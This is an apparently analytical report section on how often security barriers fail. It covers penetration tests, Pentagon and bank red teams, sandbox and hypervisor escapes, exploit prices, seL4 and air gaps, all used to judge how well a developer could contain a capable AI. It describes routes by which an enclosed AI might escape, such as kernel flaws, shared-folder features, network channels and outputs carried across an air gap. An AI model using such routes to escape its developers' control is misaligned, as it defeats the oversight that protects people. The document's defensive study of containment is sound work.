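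The average time to get in changed more than the success rate, rising from two days in 2020–21 to ten in 2023. Time may be a better sign of progress, because a success rate of 93% has almost no room to rise and will fall only when networks can keep testers out until their contract ends. But the increase is weak evidence that company networks became harder to enter, since one or two slow tests could move an average based on so few companies, and the clients were not the same each year.

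### Which tests reach the public

Both companies sell tests, and a high success rate is good advertising. How they select results therefore matters, though this doesn't mean they made the numbers up. Positive Technologies publishes results only from clients who consent. For 2019 it also kept only the "most informative" projects and left out tests with significant constraints or few target machines. The 2021–22 results follow a similar rule.

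There is a reasonable case for leaving out constrained tests. If a client lets testers attack only two machines for one afternoon, their failure is weak evidence of what a real attacker could do. But excluding these tests also raises the published rate, and Positive Technologies does not report how many projects it dropped. If it had dropped 12 projects in 2019 and the testers had failed in all of them, the rate over all 40 would have been 65% instead of 93%. A testing company also has little commercial reason to publicise a project in which its staff failed to break in.

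Other features of the tests make networks look stronger than they are. Testers obey the law, attack only machines that the client has approved, and usually work for a few days or weeks. The Positive Technologies figures for 2019 and 2021–22 also exclude attacks through Wi-Fi and attempts to trick staff, which real attackers can use. When Positive Technologies sent fake emails to clients' staff in its 2018 tests, one in three risked running malicious software on a work computer.

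Clients may also be either more or less secure than other organisations. A company that pays for a test has at least thought about security and has some money for it, and more than half of the organisations in the 2021–22 results were among Russia's largest by sales. But some may have ordered a test because they suspected a problem. In 2019 the testers found signs of earlier attacks at one company in six, although these signs included working passwords in public leaks, which attackers may never have used.

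Some of these biases raise the reported rate and others lower it, and nobody has published the data needed to measure them. I would not treat 93% as the rate for companies in general. Even after a fairly large correction, though, it would still be true that skilled testers usually get into a large company when they work under few restrictions.

### The easy ways in

Most successful testers got in without a zero-day. In 2019, Positive Technologies used already known software flaws to get into 39% of 28 companies (about 11) and zero-days to get into 14% (about four). Weak passwords were the main problem at the edge of the network. In 2020–21, stolen or guessed login details were the main way in, at 71% of companies. The next year's tests found critical weaknesses in password rules at 70% of organisations and from missing updates at 67%. Rapid7's testers collected at least one useful username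 and password in 53% of engagements, and in 86% of those where they were on the internal network.

These results show how often large organisations leave an easy way in. They show much less about how long a network would last without one, because testers with limited time choose the easiest route. The low share of zero-days therefore doesn't show that they would have failed. In 2019, Positive Technologies' staff found six zero-days that let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine, so a professional team can sometimes find a new flaw during ordinary client work.

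The few companies that kept testers out are more useful for judging what good maintenance can do. In both the 2021–22 and the 2023 results, one company kept Positive Technologies' testers off its internal network. They got only as far as a buffer zone between that network and the internet. Positive Technologies attributes both results to the company having fixed the problems that earlier tests found. Testing and repair can evidently move a company out of the 96%, although these are only two cases and may involve the same company.

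The company that kept testers out of its internal network in 2023 was still vulnerable. The testers showed that they could reach a database with the personal data of more than 460,000 people without entering that network. If only entries are counted, this test is counted as a success for the defender. An AI developer that counted only escapes would have the same problem, because an AI system might do damage through a connection that its enclosure was supposed to have.

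### Government tests

Public bodies, which do not sell testing, also report test results. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed reports of the Pentagon's attempts to hack its own weapon systems between 2012 and 2017. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), GAO's report, found that nearly all the major programmes tested had flaws that an adversary could use to disrupt their missions. In one case, two testers got into a system in an hour and had full control within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds.

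GAO said "nearly all" without giving a percentage, chose which reports to read, and did not name the weapons. The systems were also still in development, so their makers had a chance to fix the flaws before anyone used the systems in the field, but they did not always do so. One test team found that a programme had corrected only one of 20 flaws from an earlier assessment, and used the same flaws to take control again. Officials attributed this to a contractor's error.

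Some programme officials objected that the tests were unrealistic because testers had more information and access than an enemy would. The test organisations replied that enemies have more time and money. Most assessments lasted a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with the system, while a determined adversary could spend months or years on it. The testers' extra information makes up for some of that difference. The reply is persuasive for weapons that a state might study for that long. GAO also noted that the testers had mostly used basic to moderate methods, so the tests did not show the worst an attacker could do.

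A Pentagon test official told GAO that it makes no real difference to an attacker with months to spare whether a password takes hours or days to break. The rise in Positive Technologies' average from two days to ten would not help a defender much against such an attacker, unless the defender used the extra days to notice the intrusion.

The newest official account of Pentagon testing is more encouraging. DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, wrote in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that its red teams "are finding it harder to gain and retain access". The office supported 72 cyber assessment events in the 2025 fiscal year, including 16 assessments during military exercises and nine attempts to get physically into secure sites. The detailed results are classified, so outsiders cannot tell how often the teams now fail.

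Red teams can also find the work harder because they have fallen behind real attackers. DOT&E follows its remark by calling for more resources for them. In 2018 it had reported that its red teams faced similar difficulties, and estimated that defences were not improving faster than adversaries. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments* (2019) then described a widening gap between the red teams and hostile states. In its account of 2022, DOT&E said shortages of staff and resources had limited testing against attacks of the standard hostile states can mount. GAO warned in June 2026 that staff cuts at DOT&E since May 2025 had restricted its oversight of weapons, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Defences have probably improved somewhat, but the public evidence cannot show whether they improved relative to the best attackers.

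British financial regulators run a programme called CBEST, in which testers use real attackers' methods against banks and other firms that the financial system depends on. CBEST had its tenth anniversary in 2024, according to the Bank of England's *2024 CBEST Thematic* (2024). Linklaters' *Cyber focus UK regulators publish 2023 CBEST findings* (2023) notes that only participating firms used to see the results. The regulators now publish the main themes.

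The themes have not changed much. The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST Thematic* (2023) again stressed basic practices that prevent many common incidents. The regulators published their 2025 findings in January 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *UK regulators publish joint 2025 CBEST thematic report* (2026). Those findings "continue to highlight gaps in firms' foundational cyber defenses", as quoted in American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*.

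The regulators' findings are informative because major banks have money, close supervision and an obvious reason to care about security. If these banks struggle with the basics after a decade of this programme, the same problems in the commercial tests are unlikely to come only from careless clients or testing companies' advertising. However, the findings list common weaknesses without showing how often testers broke in, and the regulators may have tested different firms each year.

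### An AI developer's ordinary network

An AI developer's network resembles those in the commercial tests, with staff accounts, email, code repositories and servers that many people need to use, so the base rate from these tests is a reasonable starting estimate. Skilled outsiders who are free to choose their methods would probably get in. The estimate should be lower for a developer that has been through repeated tests and can show that it fixed the flaws they exposed. A list of security measures would not justify lowering it. Officials at one Pentagon agency gave GAO such a list as grounds for confidence in their systems but could not point to any test results, and GAO found that testers routinely defeated poorly configured measures.

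The internal tests are more relevant to an AI system that has escaped from its sandbox onto the developer's network, because it would start in roughly the position of an internal tester, with access to one machine and whatever privileges that machine gives it. In 2021–22, Positive Technologies' testers gained full control in every internal test, taking five days on average. Without specific evidence about its own network, a developer should expect the same result from a capable AI.

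An ordinary company network is therefore a poor second layer behind a sandbox. It might delay an escaped system by a few days, which would help if someone noticed the escape in that time, but Pentagon testers often went unnoticed. A developer that wants an effective second layer would have to keep the machines that run risky models separate from the company network, with their own accounts and as few connections as possible.

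### A small, purpose-built enclosure

The same rates would be a poor estimate for a small enclosure designed to hold an AI system, because much of the testers' success comes from the size of their targets. Suppose that each account on a network has a 0.3% chance of having a password that testers can guess, and that the chances are independent. A network of 1,000 accounts would then have a 95% chance of having at least one such password, while an enclosure with five accounts, managed with the same care, would have a chance of about 1.5%.

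People in one organisation follow the same password rules, so their passwords are not independent, but the effect of size does not depend on the exact numbers. Size has the same effect on the risk from old web applications, forgotten servers and missing updates. An organisation with thousands of machines has to secure nearly all of them, but the builders of a small enclosure can check every account and connection by hand and remove most of those they do not need.

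Weapon systems are a reason not to make too much of this. Testers got into nearly all of them, even though they were built for a special purpose and several programme officials told GAO that they were more secure than other systems and typically had no direct connection to the internet. GAO pointed out that a weapon has other ways in, such as its radio and radar receivers. One assessment found that a system kept out remote attackers satisfactorily but not people who could physically reach it, with or without an account. An AI system inside an enclosure is already past any defence that works only against remote attackers.

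Weapon systems are also large and complicated, however, and many use commercial software. The Pentagon had only recently made their security a priority when GAO wrote its report. The weapon systems' failures show that a special purpose and the lack of an internet connection are not enough to make a system secure. They are much weaker evidence about a small enclosure whose builders put security first.

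The commercial results cannot fill this gap because Positive Technologies left out tests with few target machines, which were the most similar to an attack on a small enclosure. Careful builders can also eliminate simple passwords and missing updates, but the risk of unknown flaws in the enclosure's own software would remain. Tests that ended at the first weak password provide hardly any evidence about that risk.

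A developer could order a test that fits its own case better. The testers would start inside the enclosure with its full design and have months to try to reach one named target outside. The developer would then publish the hours every team spent, including teams that never got out. If several teams spent a total of 20,000 hours without an escape, and we assume escapes occur at a steady rate, the developer could be 95% confident that the rate was below about one per 6,700 hours of work. This limit would hold only for testers of similar skill, and only until someone changed the enclosure.

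## Escapes from sandboxes and virtual machines

Records of escapes from sandboxes and virtual machines are better evidence about an AI enclosure than penetration tests are. The attacker in these records starts where the AI would, with code already running inside the barrier. A program in a well-made sandbox also usually has to find a flaw in the sandbox or in something the sandbox depends on, while a tester on a company network can look for a weak password.

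### How the main kinds of isolation work

Every kind of isolation depends on some code working correctly. Security engineers call this code the trusted computing base, and attackers look there for a way out.

A language sandbox works inside a single running program. The runtime, the software that executes programs in a language such as Java, checks each sensitive request from the untrusted code, such as a request to open a file. The runtime and all the library code that comes with it must be trusted.

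A browser sandbox relies partly on the operating system. The browser runs a page's code in a separate process with very few permissions, and this process must go through a more privileged part of the browser for anything else. The sandbox depends on that privileged part, on the kernel that keeps processes apart, and on any driver the page's code can reach, such as the graphics driver.

A container is a group of ordinary programs that can access only some of the machine's files, network connections and other programs. All the containers on a machine share its kernel, so a flaw almost anywhere in the kernel may let a program escape its container.

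A virtual machine has its own kernel, which runs on simulated hardware. An attacker who controls the whole virtual machine still has to get through the hypervisor or the programs that simulate disks, network cards and other devices. Amazon's Firecracker runs virtual machines with very few simulated devices.

The size of the trusted part varies widely between hypervisors. KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, is a module of the kernel. As CNews' *Где остановится атака* (2026) explains, it runs with the same privileges as the kernel's networking and memory code, so a flaw in that code can also let an attacker escape the virtual machine. Xen, an older hypervisor, is a separate and much smaller program that runs beneath the operating systems, although its device drivers usually run in one privileged virtual machine.

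A small trusted part is safer mainly because it has fewer flaws. Suppose programmers leave one usable flaw in every million lines of code on average. A trusted part of 20 million lines would have about 20 flaws, while one of 50,000 lines would have a 95% chance of having none. Real flaws are not spread so evenly, and an attacker can use only those in code that handles requests from inside the barrier. Removing a feature helps because it leaves less code and fewer ways to reach the code that remains.

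### The Java sandbox

Web pages could once include small Java programs called applets. The Java sandbox was supposed to stop applets from doing things like reading the visitor's files, but it often failed. According to Fraunhofer IEM, a German research institute, Java was the number one attack route for cybercriminals in 2013 and 2014.

In *An In-Depth Study of More Than Ten Years of Java Exploitation* (2016), Holzinger, Triller and colleagues collected 87 exploits from public databases, hacking toolkits and a security research company. They tested each exploit, discarded those that did not work, cut the others down to their essential code and merged duplicates. This left 61 distinct exploits. Of these, 56 broke the Java sandbox completely, three leaked information and two could only make the system unusable.

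The study is much better evidence of why the sandbox failed than of how often attacks succeeded. People publish exploits that work, so a collection of published exploits cannot show how many attempts failed, and the 92% figure is not a success rate for attacks on Java. The collection is also not a fair sample of criminal attacks, since 52 of the original 87 exploits came from one research company.

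Much of the trouble came from how much code Java trusted. Java gave its entire standard library full privileges, and more than a dozen mechanisms had to work together to stop untrusted code from misusing them. In 22 of the 61 exploits, untrusted code got trusted library code to make a request on its behalf. This worked because some library functions checked only their immediate caller. Holzinger and colleagues concluded that changing those functions would have stopped all 22 exploits.

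Java's owners often fixed a particular flaw without fixing its cause, so attackers could switch to a similar flaw. With minor changes, one exploit for a 2013 flaw still worked on the next major version of Java. The sandbox also became more complicated. Java 7 originally barred untrusted programs from four packages of library code, and a later release of Java 8 barred them from 47. *Evaluating the Flexibility of the Java Sandbox* (2015) started from the hypothesis that the sandbox was more flexible than programmers needed, and that this complexity made it less secure.

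Chrome stopped running Java applets in 2015 and Firefox in 2017. Java's developers marked the security manager, which enforced the Java sandbox's rules, for removal in Java 17 (2021) and permanently disabled it in Java 24 (2025). Because people abandon the worst barriers, those still in use have a better record than barriers overall.

### The browser sandbox

Google found that none of the browser escapes identified in 2025 was generic to the sandbox, but this finding is based on a handful of cases. Charrier and colleagues describe five. Two relied on parts of Windows and Android, and three on graphics software for particular chips or for Apple devices. Google contrasts these with generic escapes from 2021 and 2023.

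Each escape depended on a particular system or device, although the browser's own code had mistakes too. In one of the graphics cases the browser failed to check a series of commands properly, and in another its graphics layer gave Apple's software the wrong size for a block of memory. Browser makers can harden their own code, but they still have to pass some of a page's commands to software that other companies wrote.

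The prizes at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest that pays for previously unknown flaws, fit this pattern fairly well. In the 2026 rules, the organiser, Zero Day Initiative, offered $75,000 for taking over only the process that runs a page's code in Chrome or Edge. Escaping that process through the Windows kernel raised the prize to $125,000, and escaping through the browser's own sandbox raised it to $175,000. The sandbox escape therefore added $100,000, twice as much as the kernel escape. For Apple's Safari, however, the kernel escape carried the higher prize.

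Top researchers can still escape a browser's own sandbox. On 14 May 2026, Orange Tsai of the Taiwanese company DEVCORE won $175,000 for escaping Edge's sandbox by chaining four flaws. The prize rules required the escape to be through Edge itself.

### Virtual machine escapes at Pwn2Own

Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative reported the results in daily posts, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (2025) and *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026). The table combines these results with the amounts SecurityWeek gave for the 2025 contest.

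| Date | Product | Kind | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 May 2025 | Oracle VirtualBox | Virtual machine | $40,000 |
| 15 May 2025 | Docker Desktop | Container | $60,000 |
| 16 May 2025 | VMware ESXi | Virtual machine | $150,000 |
| 16 May 2025 | Oracle VirtualBox | Virtual machine | $40,000 |
| 17 May 2025 | Oracle VirtualBox, then full control of Windows | Virtual machine | $70,000 |
| May 2025 | VMware ESXi | Virtual machine | $112,500 |
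| May 2025 | VMware Workstation | Virtual machine | $80,000 |
| 14 May 2026 | NVIDIA Container Toolkit | Container | $50,000 |
| 16 May 2026 | VMware ESXi, then into another virtual machine | Virtual machine | $200,000 |

VirtualBox and Workstation run on top of an ordinary operating system, while companies install ESXi directly on their servers. The exploit of 16 May 2025 was the contest's first successful attack on ESXi, and Childs reports that it needed only one flaw. A year later the same researcher, Nguyen Hoang Thach of STARLabs, also got from one virtual machine into another on the same server. Cloud companies fear this result most, because the other virtual machine may belong to a different customer.

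Contest escapes differ in how much control they give an attacker. Broadcom, which owns VMware, published an advisory on a flaw that a contestant reported through the 2025 contest. On Workstation, the flaw could let an attacker run code on the computer itself, but on ESXi another sandbox around the process that supports each virtual machine would contain the attack. This extra layer is probably one reason ESXi exploits earned more.

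### Hypervisor flaws in real attacks

Attackers have also used escapes outside contests. On 4 March 2025, Broadcom's *VMware ESXi, Workstation, and Fusion updates address multiple vulnerabilities* announced fixes for three flaws. According to SecurityWeek's *Broadcom Patches 3 VMware Zero-Days Exploited in the Wild*, attackers were already exploiting all three, and Microsoft had told Broadcom about it.

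*The Great VM Escape*, by the security company Huntress, describes a December 2025 intrusion in which someone used a toolkit for escaping from ESXi virtual machines. Huntress believes with moderate confidence that the toolkit used the same three flaws. It worked on 155 builds of ESXi. One component dated from November 2023, so the toolkit's makers may have had a working escape for more than a year before the fixes came out. The toolkit probably relied partly on features for sharing files and passing messages between a virtual machine and its host, which are convenient but not needed for isolation.

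The intruder had entered the company's network through a compromised remote-access account or device, a less sophisticated method than the escape. Huntress stopped the attack before it could cause the most serious damage. Other organisations remained exposed long after the fixes were released. SecurityWeek reported that more than 30,000 ESXi systems reachable from the internet may still have had one of the flaws on 8 January 2026. By early February, ransomware groups were using another of the three flaws, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Warns VMware ESXi Vulnerability Is Being Exploited in Ransomware Campaigns* (2026).

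### Two ways out of KVM in 2026

Researchers found two notable escapes from KVM virtual machines in 2026. No confirmed attacks had been reported when the escapes became public. Хакер's *Linux-уязвимость Januscape позволяет атаковать хост из гостевой VM* (2026) covers a flaw that Hyunwoo Kim, an independent researcher, found in KVM itself. The flaw had existed for about 16 years, and adding one line of code fixed it. Kim's was reportedly the first known KVM escape to work on both Intel and AMD processors.

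An attacker could reach this flaw only where nested virtualisation (running one virtual machine inside another) was switched on. Most ordinary systems never ran the flawed code. A security specialist quoted in SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape* thought this was why it had received so little review. Someone building an enclosure can easily remove an optional feature like this.

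The other escape, PwnEscape, became public in October. Paulos Yibelo found it when the cloud company Vercel challenged people to break its sandbox. Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape* traces the flaw to the Linux networking code that handles traffic from virtual machines, which is part of neither Firecracker nor KVM. Firecracker's developers had kept their own program small, but the sandbox's security still depended on a large kernel.

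The demonstration attacked an easier target than a well-run service would be. According to iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout*, Yibelo ran Firecracker with full privileges and without the extra confinement that its developers expect people to use. Amazon said its own cloud services were not affected. PwnEscape shows that an attacker can escape Firecracker through the kernel, but not that every Firecracker installation was vulnerable to the same attack.

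### Attempts that nobody counts

As with most breach records, hardly anyone counts failed attempts, so we can't calculate how often attempts to escape succeed. Counting years without a known escape only partly makes up for this, because escapes can go undetected. For example, if the makers of the ESXi toolkit were using it in 2024, there were escapes through those flaws that year, even though none were known at the time.

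Pwn2Own comes closest to showing how many attempts are made, because it publishes a schedule before the contest starts. In 2026 there were two registered attempts on ESXi; one succeeded and one failed. These results don't establish the success rate of all attempts on ESXi, because contestants usually register when they think they have a working exploit, after preparation that may have taken months. Researchers who looked for an exploit and found nothing do not appear on the schedule. Contestants also get only three tries of ten minutes each, so a failure may only mean that the exploit was unreliable.

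Childs's schedule had no entries for Hyper-V (Microsoft's hypervisor), KVM, Firecracker or the container systems Docker Engine and containerd. For KVM, at least, this is weak evidence of security, because anyone with an escape had a strong reason to take it elsewhere. Google's bounty programme paid $250,000 for Kim's KVM exploit, five times what Pwn2Own offered for the same kind of escape. A researcher of the same name entered a different Linux exploit in the May contest and won $5,000.

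### What exploit prices can measure

Exploit prices could substitute for the missing data on attempts. If an exploit takes more work, its maker should want more money, so a high price might indicate a strong barrier. Pwn2Own's 2026 prize list is useful for this because a single organiser set all the amounts.

| Target | Prize |
|---|---|
| Control of the kernel from an ordinary account: Linux, Windows, macOS | $20,000, $30,000, $60,000 |
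| KVM | $50,000 |
| Docker Engine or containerd | $60,000 |
| Firecracker | $100,000 |
| VMware ESXi | $150,000 |
| Chrome or Edge, through the browser's sandbox | $175,000 |
| Microsoft Hyper-V | $250,000 |

Escaping most of the virtual machines earns a larger prize than escaping the containers, as the size of their trusted parts would suggest. KVM is an exception. Its prize is smaller than a container's and half that of Firecracker, which runs on KVM. The browser prize also covers taking over the page's process, which earns $75,000 on its own.

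Prices vary even more between buyers. Google paid $250,000 for Kim's escape, while Yibelo received $50,000 for his, the most that Vercel's challenge paid for one finding. Cybernews' *Massive zero-day* quotes an engineer who claimed, without evidence, that the exploit would sell for $1 million underground. The two escapes were not identical, but the fivefold gap between payments made within a few months of each other reflects the buyers' budgets more than the difficulty of the work.

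Rising prices don't prove that barriers have become stronger either. A price can rise because exploits are harder to make or because more people want them. The Firecracker prize went up in 2026 because Amazon's cloud division co-sponsored the contest (Childs, 2026, *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026*). Childs also announced higher browser prizes for that year, although the prize for taking over only the page's process in Firefox stayed at $50,000. The increases fit the evidence that browsers have become harder to attack but don't prove it. The ESXi prize stayed at $150,000, the same as a year earlier (Zero Day Initiative, *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin and Introducing an AI Category*), even though two people had won money for ESXi exploits in between.

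Average payments are an even worse measure of how hard hacking is. Pwn2Own Berlin's average payment per flaw fell 28%, from about $38,500 in 2025 ($1,078,750 for 28 flaws) to about $27,600 in 2026 ($1,298,250 for 47). This doesn't necessarily mean hacking became easier, because the 2026 contest listed many more AI products, most of them with prizes of $20,000 to $40,000.

A claimed prize is better evidence of how hard an escape is than an unclaimed one. If a team accepts $200,000 for an ESXi escape, the money was probably enough to justify the work, although the team may also have valued the publicity. The prize therefore puts a rough upper limit on the difficulty. An unclaimed prize doesn't set a lower limit, because an exploit may be too hard to make at that price, or someone may already have one and a better offer for it.

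### Why a price limits effort but not what is possible

Suppose a skilled researcher's time costs $100 an hour. A $200,000 prize then pays for 2,000 hours, or about a year of work. If the researcher expects only an even chance of finding a flaw, the search is worth at most 1,000 hours. People who work for prizes will therefore not search for flaws they expect to take much longer to find.

Suppose one hypervisor has a flaw that takes 10,000 hours to find, and another has no flaws at all. Finding the flaw would cost $1 million, so nobody looks that hard for a $200,000 prize, and both hypervisors have a perfect record. A buyer can't tell from those records which one would withstand an attacker who is willing to keep looking.

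Some human attackers have reasons other than prize money to continue. States may value access to a particular target far more than any public prize, and Huntress thought that the makers of the ESXi toolkit were well resourced. The amount of computing that a developer lets an AI system use limits how much effort the system can put into escaping a sandbox or virtual machine, regardless of the price an exploit would sell for.

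Cheaper searching also makes harder-to-find flaws worth looking for. If the cost of an hour's work fell from $100 to $10, a $200,000 prize would pay for 20,000 hours instead of 2,000, more than enough to find a flaw that takes 10,000. The specialist quoted by SC Media estimated that AI had already made scanning neglected code about ten times cheaper, and Yibelo's team used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in its work on PwnEscape. Prices from before 2026 are therefore poor evidence of how long a barrier will last now.

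### Consequences for an AI enclosure

A developer that puts a capable AI in an ordinary container or virtual machine should expect that it could eventually get out if it tried. People have escaped from every widely used kind of isolation, including products from companies with large security teams. Nobody has the data to say how long an escape would take. Escapes may be rarer when the trusted part of the system is small. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because researchers have not put equal effort into each product, but the reasoning is sound and the prizes for escapes are mostly consistent with it.

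Many of the recorded escapes went through components next to the central barrier, such as graphics software, file sharing, optional features or the host's network code. An AI that only needs to write and run programs can work without graphics, shared folders and nested virtualisation, so the developer can remove these before giving the AI access. But a browser maker or cloud company has to keep many such features for its customers.

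The network connection is harder to give up, because an enclosed AI is of little use if no data can get in or out. The developer can at least restrict the connection to a simple channel that carries only a few kinds of message. The code that handles this channel then becomes part of the trusted code and needs the same scrutiny as the hypervisor.

Extra layers help most when they depend on different code. Firecracker's confinement would have made Yibelo's attack harder, but the same Linux kernel enforces that confinement, so an attacker who can change the kernel's memory may be able to get around both layers. Running each risky model on its own physical machine would put other people's virtual machines out of the attacker's reach, but the barrier between that machine and the company network should also have a trusted part small enough for people to check completely.

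## Barriers built to a higher standard than ordinary software

Almost every barrier in the records so far was a commercial product or a company network whose makers had many aims besides security. The makers of a few barriers put security first, and some of those barriers have no publicly known break. These cases are the place to look for a reason to exempt a particular AI safeguard from the default expectation of frequent failure.

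### The seL4 kernel and its proof

seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that does only the few jobs that need full control of the machine and leaves the rest to ordinary programs. It can also act as a hypervisor. It has about 10,000 lines of C code, compared with tens of millions in Linux. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) announced in *seL4* that they had proved the code correct.

The proof shows that the kernel's C code never does anything its specification does not allow. The specification states in formal logic what each kernel operation should do. The proof therefore rules out whole classes of mistakes that attackers commonly exploit, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. A computer checks every step of the proof.

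A kernel can match its specification and still be insecure if the specification is bad, so seL4's developers also proved security properties. Their article *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes the main ones. A program running on seL4 can't change data unless the system's access policy allows it, and it can't gain more access than the policy gives it. It also can't learn another program's secrets without permission, except through timing, such as how long an operation takes.

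*What the Proofs Assume*, published by seL4's developers, lists what they have not proved. About 340 lines of low-level code and 1,200 lines of start-up code fall outside the proof, so people have to check them by hand. The proof also assumes that the hardware matches the formal model, and that devices that can write directly to memory are either absent or behave properly. The hardware is probably the largest of these risks, because a processor is far more complicated than 1,540 lines of code.

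The proofs also cover some processors more fully than others. seL4's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the fullest set for 32-bit Arm processors, where the proofs extend to the compiled program. For the 64-bit Arm and x86 processors that most data centres use, the page lists a proof that the C code is correct. An AI developer that ran seL4 on its servers would therefore get less assurance than the strongest descriptions of seL4 suggest.

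### DARPA's helicopter trials

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, tested seL4 in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, first on a hobby quadcopter and then on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. In 2013 a red team broke into the original helicopter's computers and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere. Boeing's engineers had been confident that nobody could do this, according to DARPA's *HACMS*.

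The engineers then rebuilt the helicopter's mission computer, which communicates with the ground and runs the camera. They put the old software into virtual machines on seL4, divided it into parts and rewrote the critical ones. The camera software stayed in a virtual machine with an ordinary copy of Linux, which they expected to have flaws. That virtual machine could send data to the rest of the system only through a narrow channel, and the program at the other end checked what it received.

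The red team attacked the rebuilt helicopter from outside for six weeks and failed. DARPA then gave the team all the code and documentation, along with full privileges inside the camera's virtual machine, but the team still could not break out of the virtual machine. In February 2017 the team attacked again during a flight with people aboard and could not affect the helicopter's safe operation.

This is the closest public equivalent to the test an AI developer would need, because the attackers started inside the barrier, knew its full design and had a definite target outside. It also compares the same aircraft before and after the change. The main gap is that DARPA does not say how long the team spent inside. The six weeks were for the attack from outside, which is less relevant to an AI already inside the barrier.

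DARPA also claims more for the mathematics than seL4's developers do. It describes the attackers as "mathematically guaranteed" to remain in the camera's part of the system. The developers had proved properties of the kernel and of much of the code that sets up the separate parts, but their argument for the helicopter as a whole was informal. The helicopter's network software was ordinary C code without a proof. Messages were encrypted, so an attacker who took over that software still could not forge a command to the flight computer.

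### Lockdown Mode

Apple's Lockdown Mode, an optional setting introduced in 2022 for people whom spyware companies may target, takes a much simpler approach and turns off features that attackers often use. It blocks most types of message attachment and some complex web technologies (MacRumors, *Apple Says No iPhone in Lockdown Mode Has Ever Been Hacked*, 2026). Web fonts and some images may not appear, and the phone will not automatically join insecure Wi-Fi networks or use 2G and 3G mobile networks (9to5Mac, 2026).

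In March 2026, Apple said it was "not aware of any successful mercenary spyware attacks" on a device in Lockdown Mode. MacTrast's *iPhones in Lockdown Mode Have Never Been Hacked* quotes Donncha Ó Cearbhaill, who runs Amnesty International's security lab, as saying that he and his colleagues had seen no evidence of a successful attack either. Amnesty has no commercial interest in Apple's reputation, so his statement is an important check on Apple's.

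Both statements are narrower than the headlines because they cover only detected attacks that used spyware sold by companies. Google's threat analysts think attackers have been getting better at hiding, and phone owners have few ways to look for an intruder. Nobody has published how many people use Lockdown Mode or how often attackers have tried to break it. Attackers may also avoid phones in Lockdown Mode because their owners are more likely than most to have an expert examine the device.

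The lack of a known break in Lockdown Mode is stronger evidence than it would be for a product that nobody attacks. Spyware companies were responsible for at least 15 of the zero-days that Google counted in 2025, so they had working exploits for some products, and their customers want to reach the high-risk people the mode is meant to protect. When Apple announced the mode, a Toronto spyware expert quoted by Fortune (2022) expected it to raise spyware companies' costs. Four years without a known break fits that prediction, but doesn't show that the features the mode leaves on have no usable flaw.

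### Air gaps

An air gap removes the network connection, but attackers have crossed air gaps by getting people to carry malware across. The most famous case is Stuxnet, discovered in 2010. It reached the control systems of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, which had no internet connection, partly by spreading through USB drives. It then made centrifuges run at damaging speeds while their operators saw normal readings. Its instructions were built in, so it could do this without contact with its makers.

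In 2021, the Slovak security company ESET reviewed the known malware built to attack air-gapped networks, which are isolated from outside networks. It counted only sets of programs that work together to pass information secretly between an isolated network and an outside attacker. SecurityWeek reported that ESET found 17 such sets from a 15-year period, all of which used USB drives and attacked only Windows machines. Four had come to light in 2020. Cybersecurity Help's *17 malicious frameworks target air-gapped networks for espionage* notes that connecting a physical device is the only way to move data into or out of an air-gapped network.

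ESET has since found more cases. TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* describes a group called GoldenJackal that stole information from isolated government systems at least three times, again using USB drives.

Researchers have also devised many ways to send data across an air gap without physical media, like the cooling fan that Yampolskiy imagined sending Morse code. ESET reported on WeLiveSecurity (2021) that none of them had appeared in a publicly disclosed attack. This is only partly reassuring, because an attacker who can use a USB drive doesn't need a harder method. If a developer banned all removable media, only these methods would be left, and the record contains almost no evidence about how well they would work.

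Seventeen sets of malware in 15 years is a small number, but it can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody has counted air-gapped networks or failed attempts to cross into them. The cases do show that air gaps fail through the people who carry data across them and the programs that open the files. An air gap replaces trust in network software with trust in those people and programs.

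These attackers also had to get their software across the air gap before they could do anything, whereas an AI held behind one would already be inside. It would only need something to come out, and a developer would be bringing its work out every day.

### How much a clean record can prove

Statisticians have a simple rule for estimating the risk of something that has not happened yet. Suppose a barrier has withstood n independent attempts, and let p be the unknown chance that an attempt succeeds. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that would make such a clean record only 5% likely:

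(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. For shorter series, the exact equation is more accurate.

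| Attempts, all unsuccessful | 95% upper bound on the chance of success per attempt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | one in a million |

DARPA's account describes five unsuccessful rounds of attack on the rebuilt aircraft: one on the quadcopter, three on the helicopter, and a public challenge at the DEF CON hacker conference. These rounds were not independent, but even if they had been, the chance that the next comparable attack would succeed could be as high as 45%. For Lockdown Mode, the number of attacks is unknown, so the same calculation gives no upper limit.

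Even a few trials, like those on the helicopter, can distinguish a strong barrier from a weak one. Suppose an observer thinks the rebuilt helicopter is equally likely to be like an ordinary company network, where a red team succeeds 90% of the time, or a strong barrier, where the team succeeds 1% of the time. An attack has a 10% chance of failing in the first case and a 99% chance in the second, so after one failed attack the observer should be about 91% confident that the barrier is strong. But the same result barely distinguishes a 1% chance of success from one in a million, since the attack would almost certainly fail in both cases.

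The trials are therefore good evidence that builders can do much better than the base rate for ordinary systems, but very weak evidence that a barrier would withstand thousands of serious attempts.

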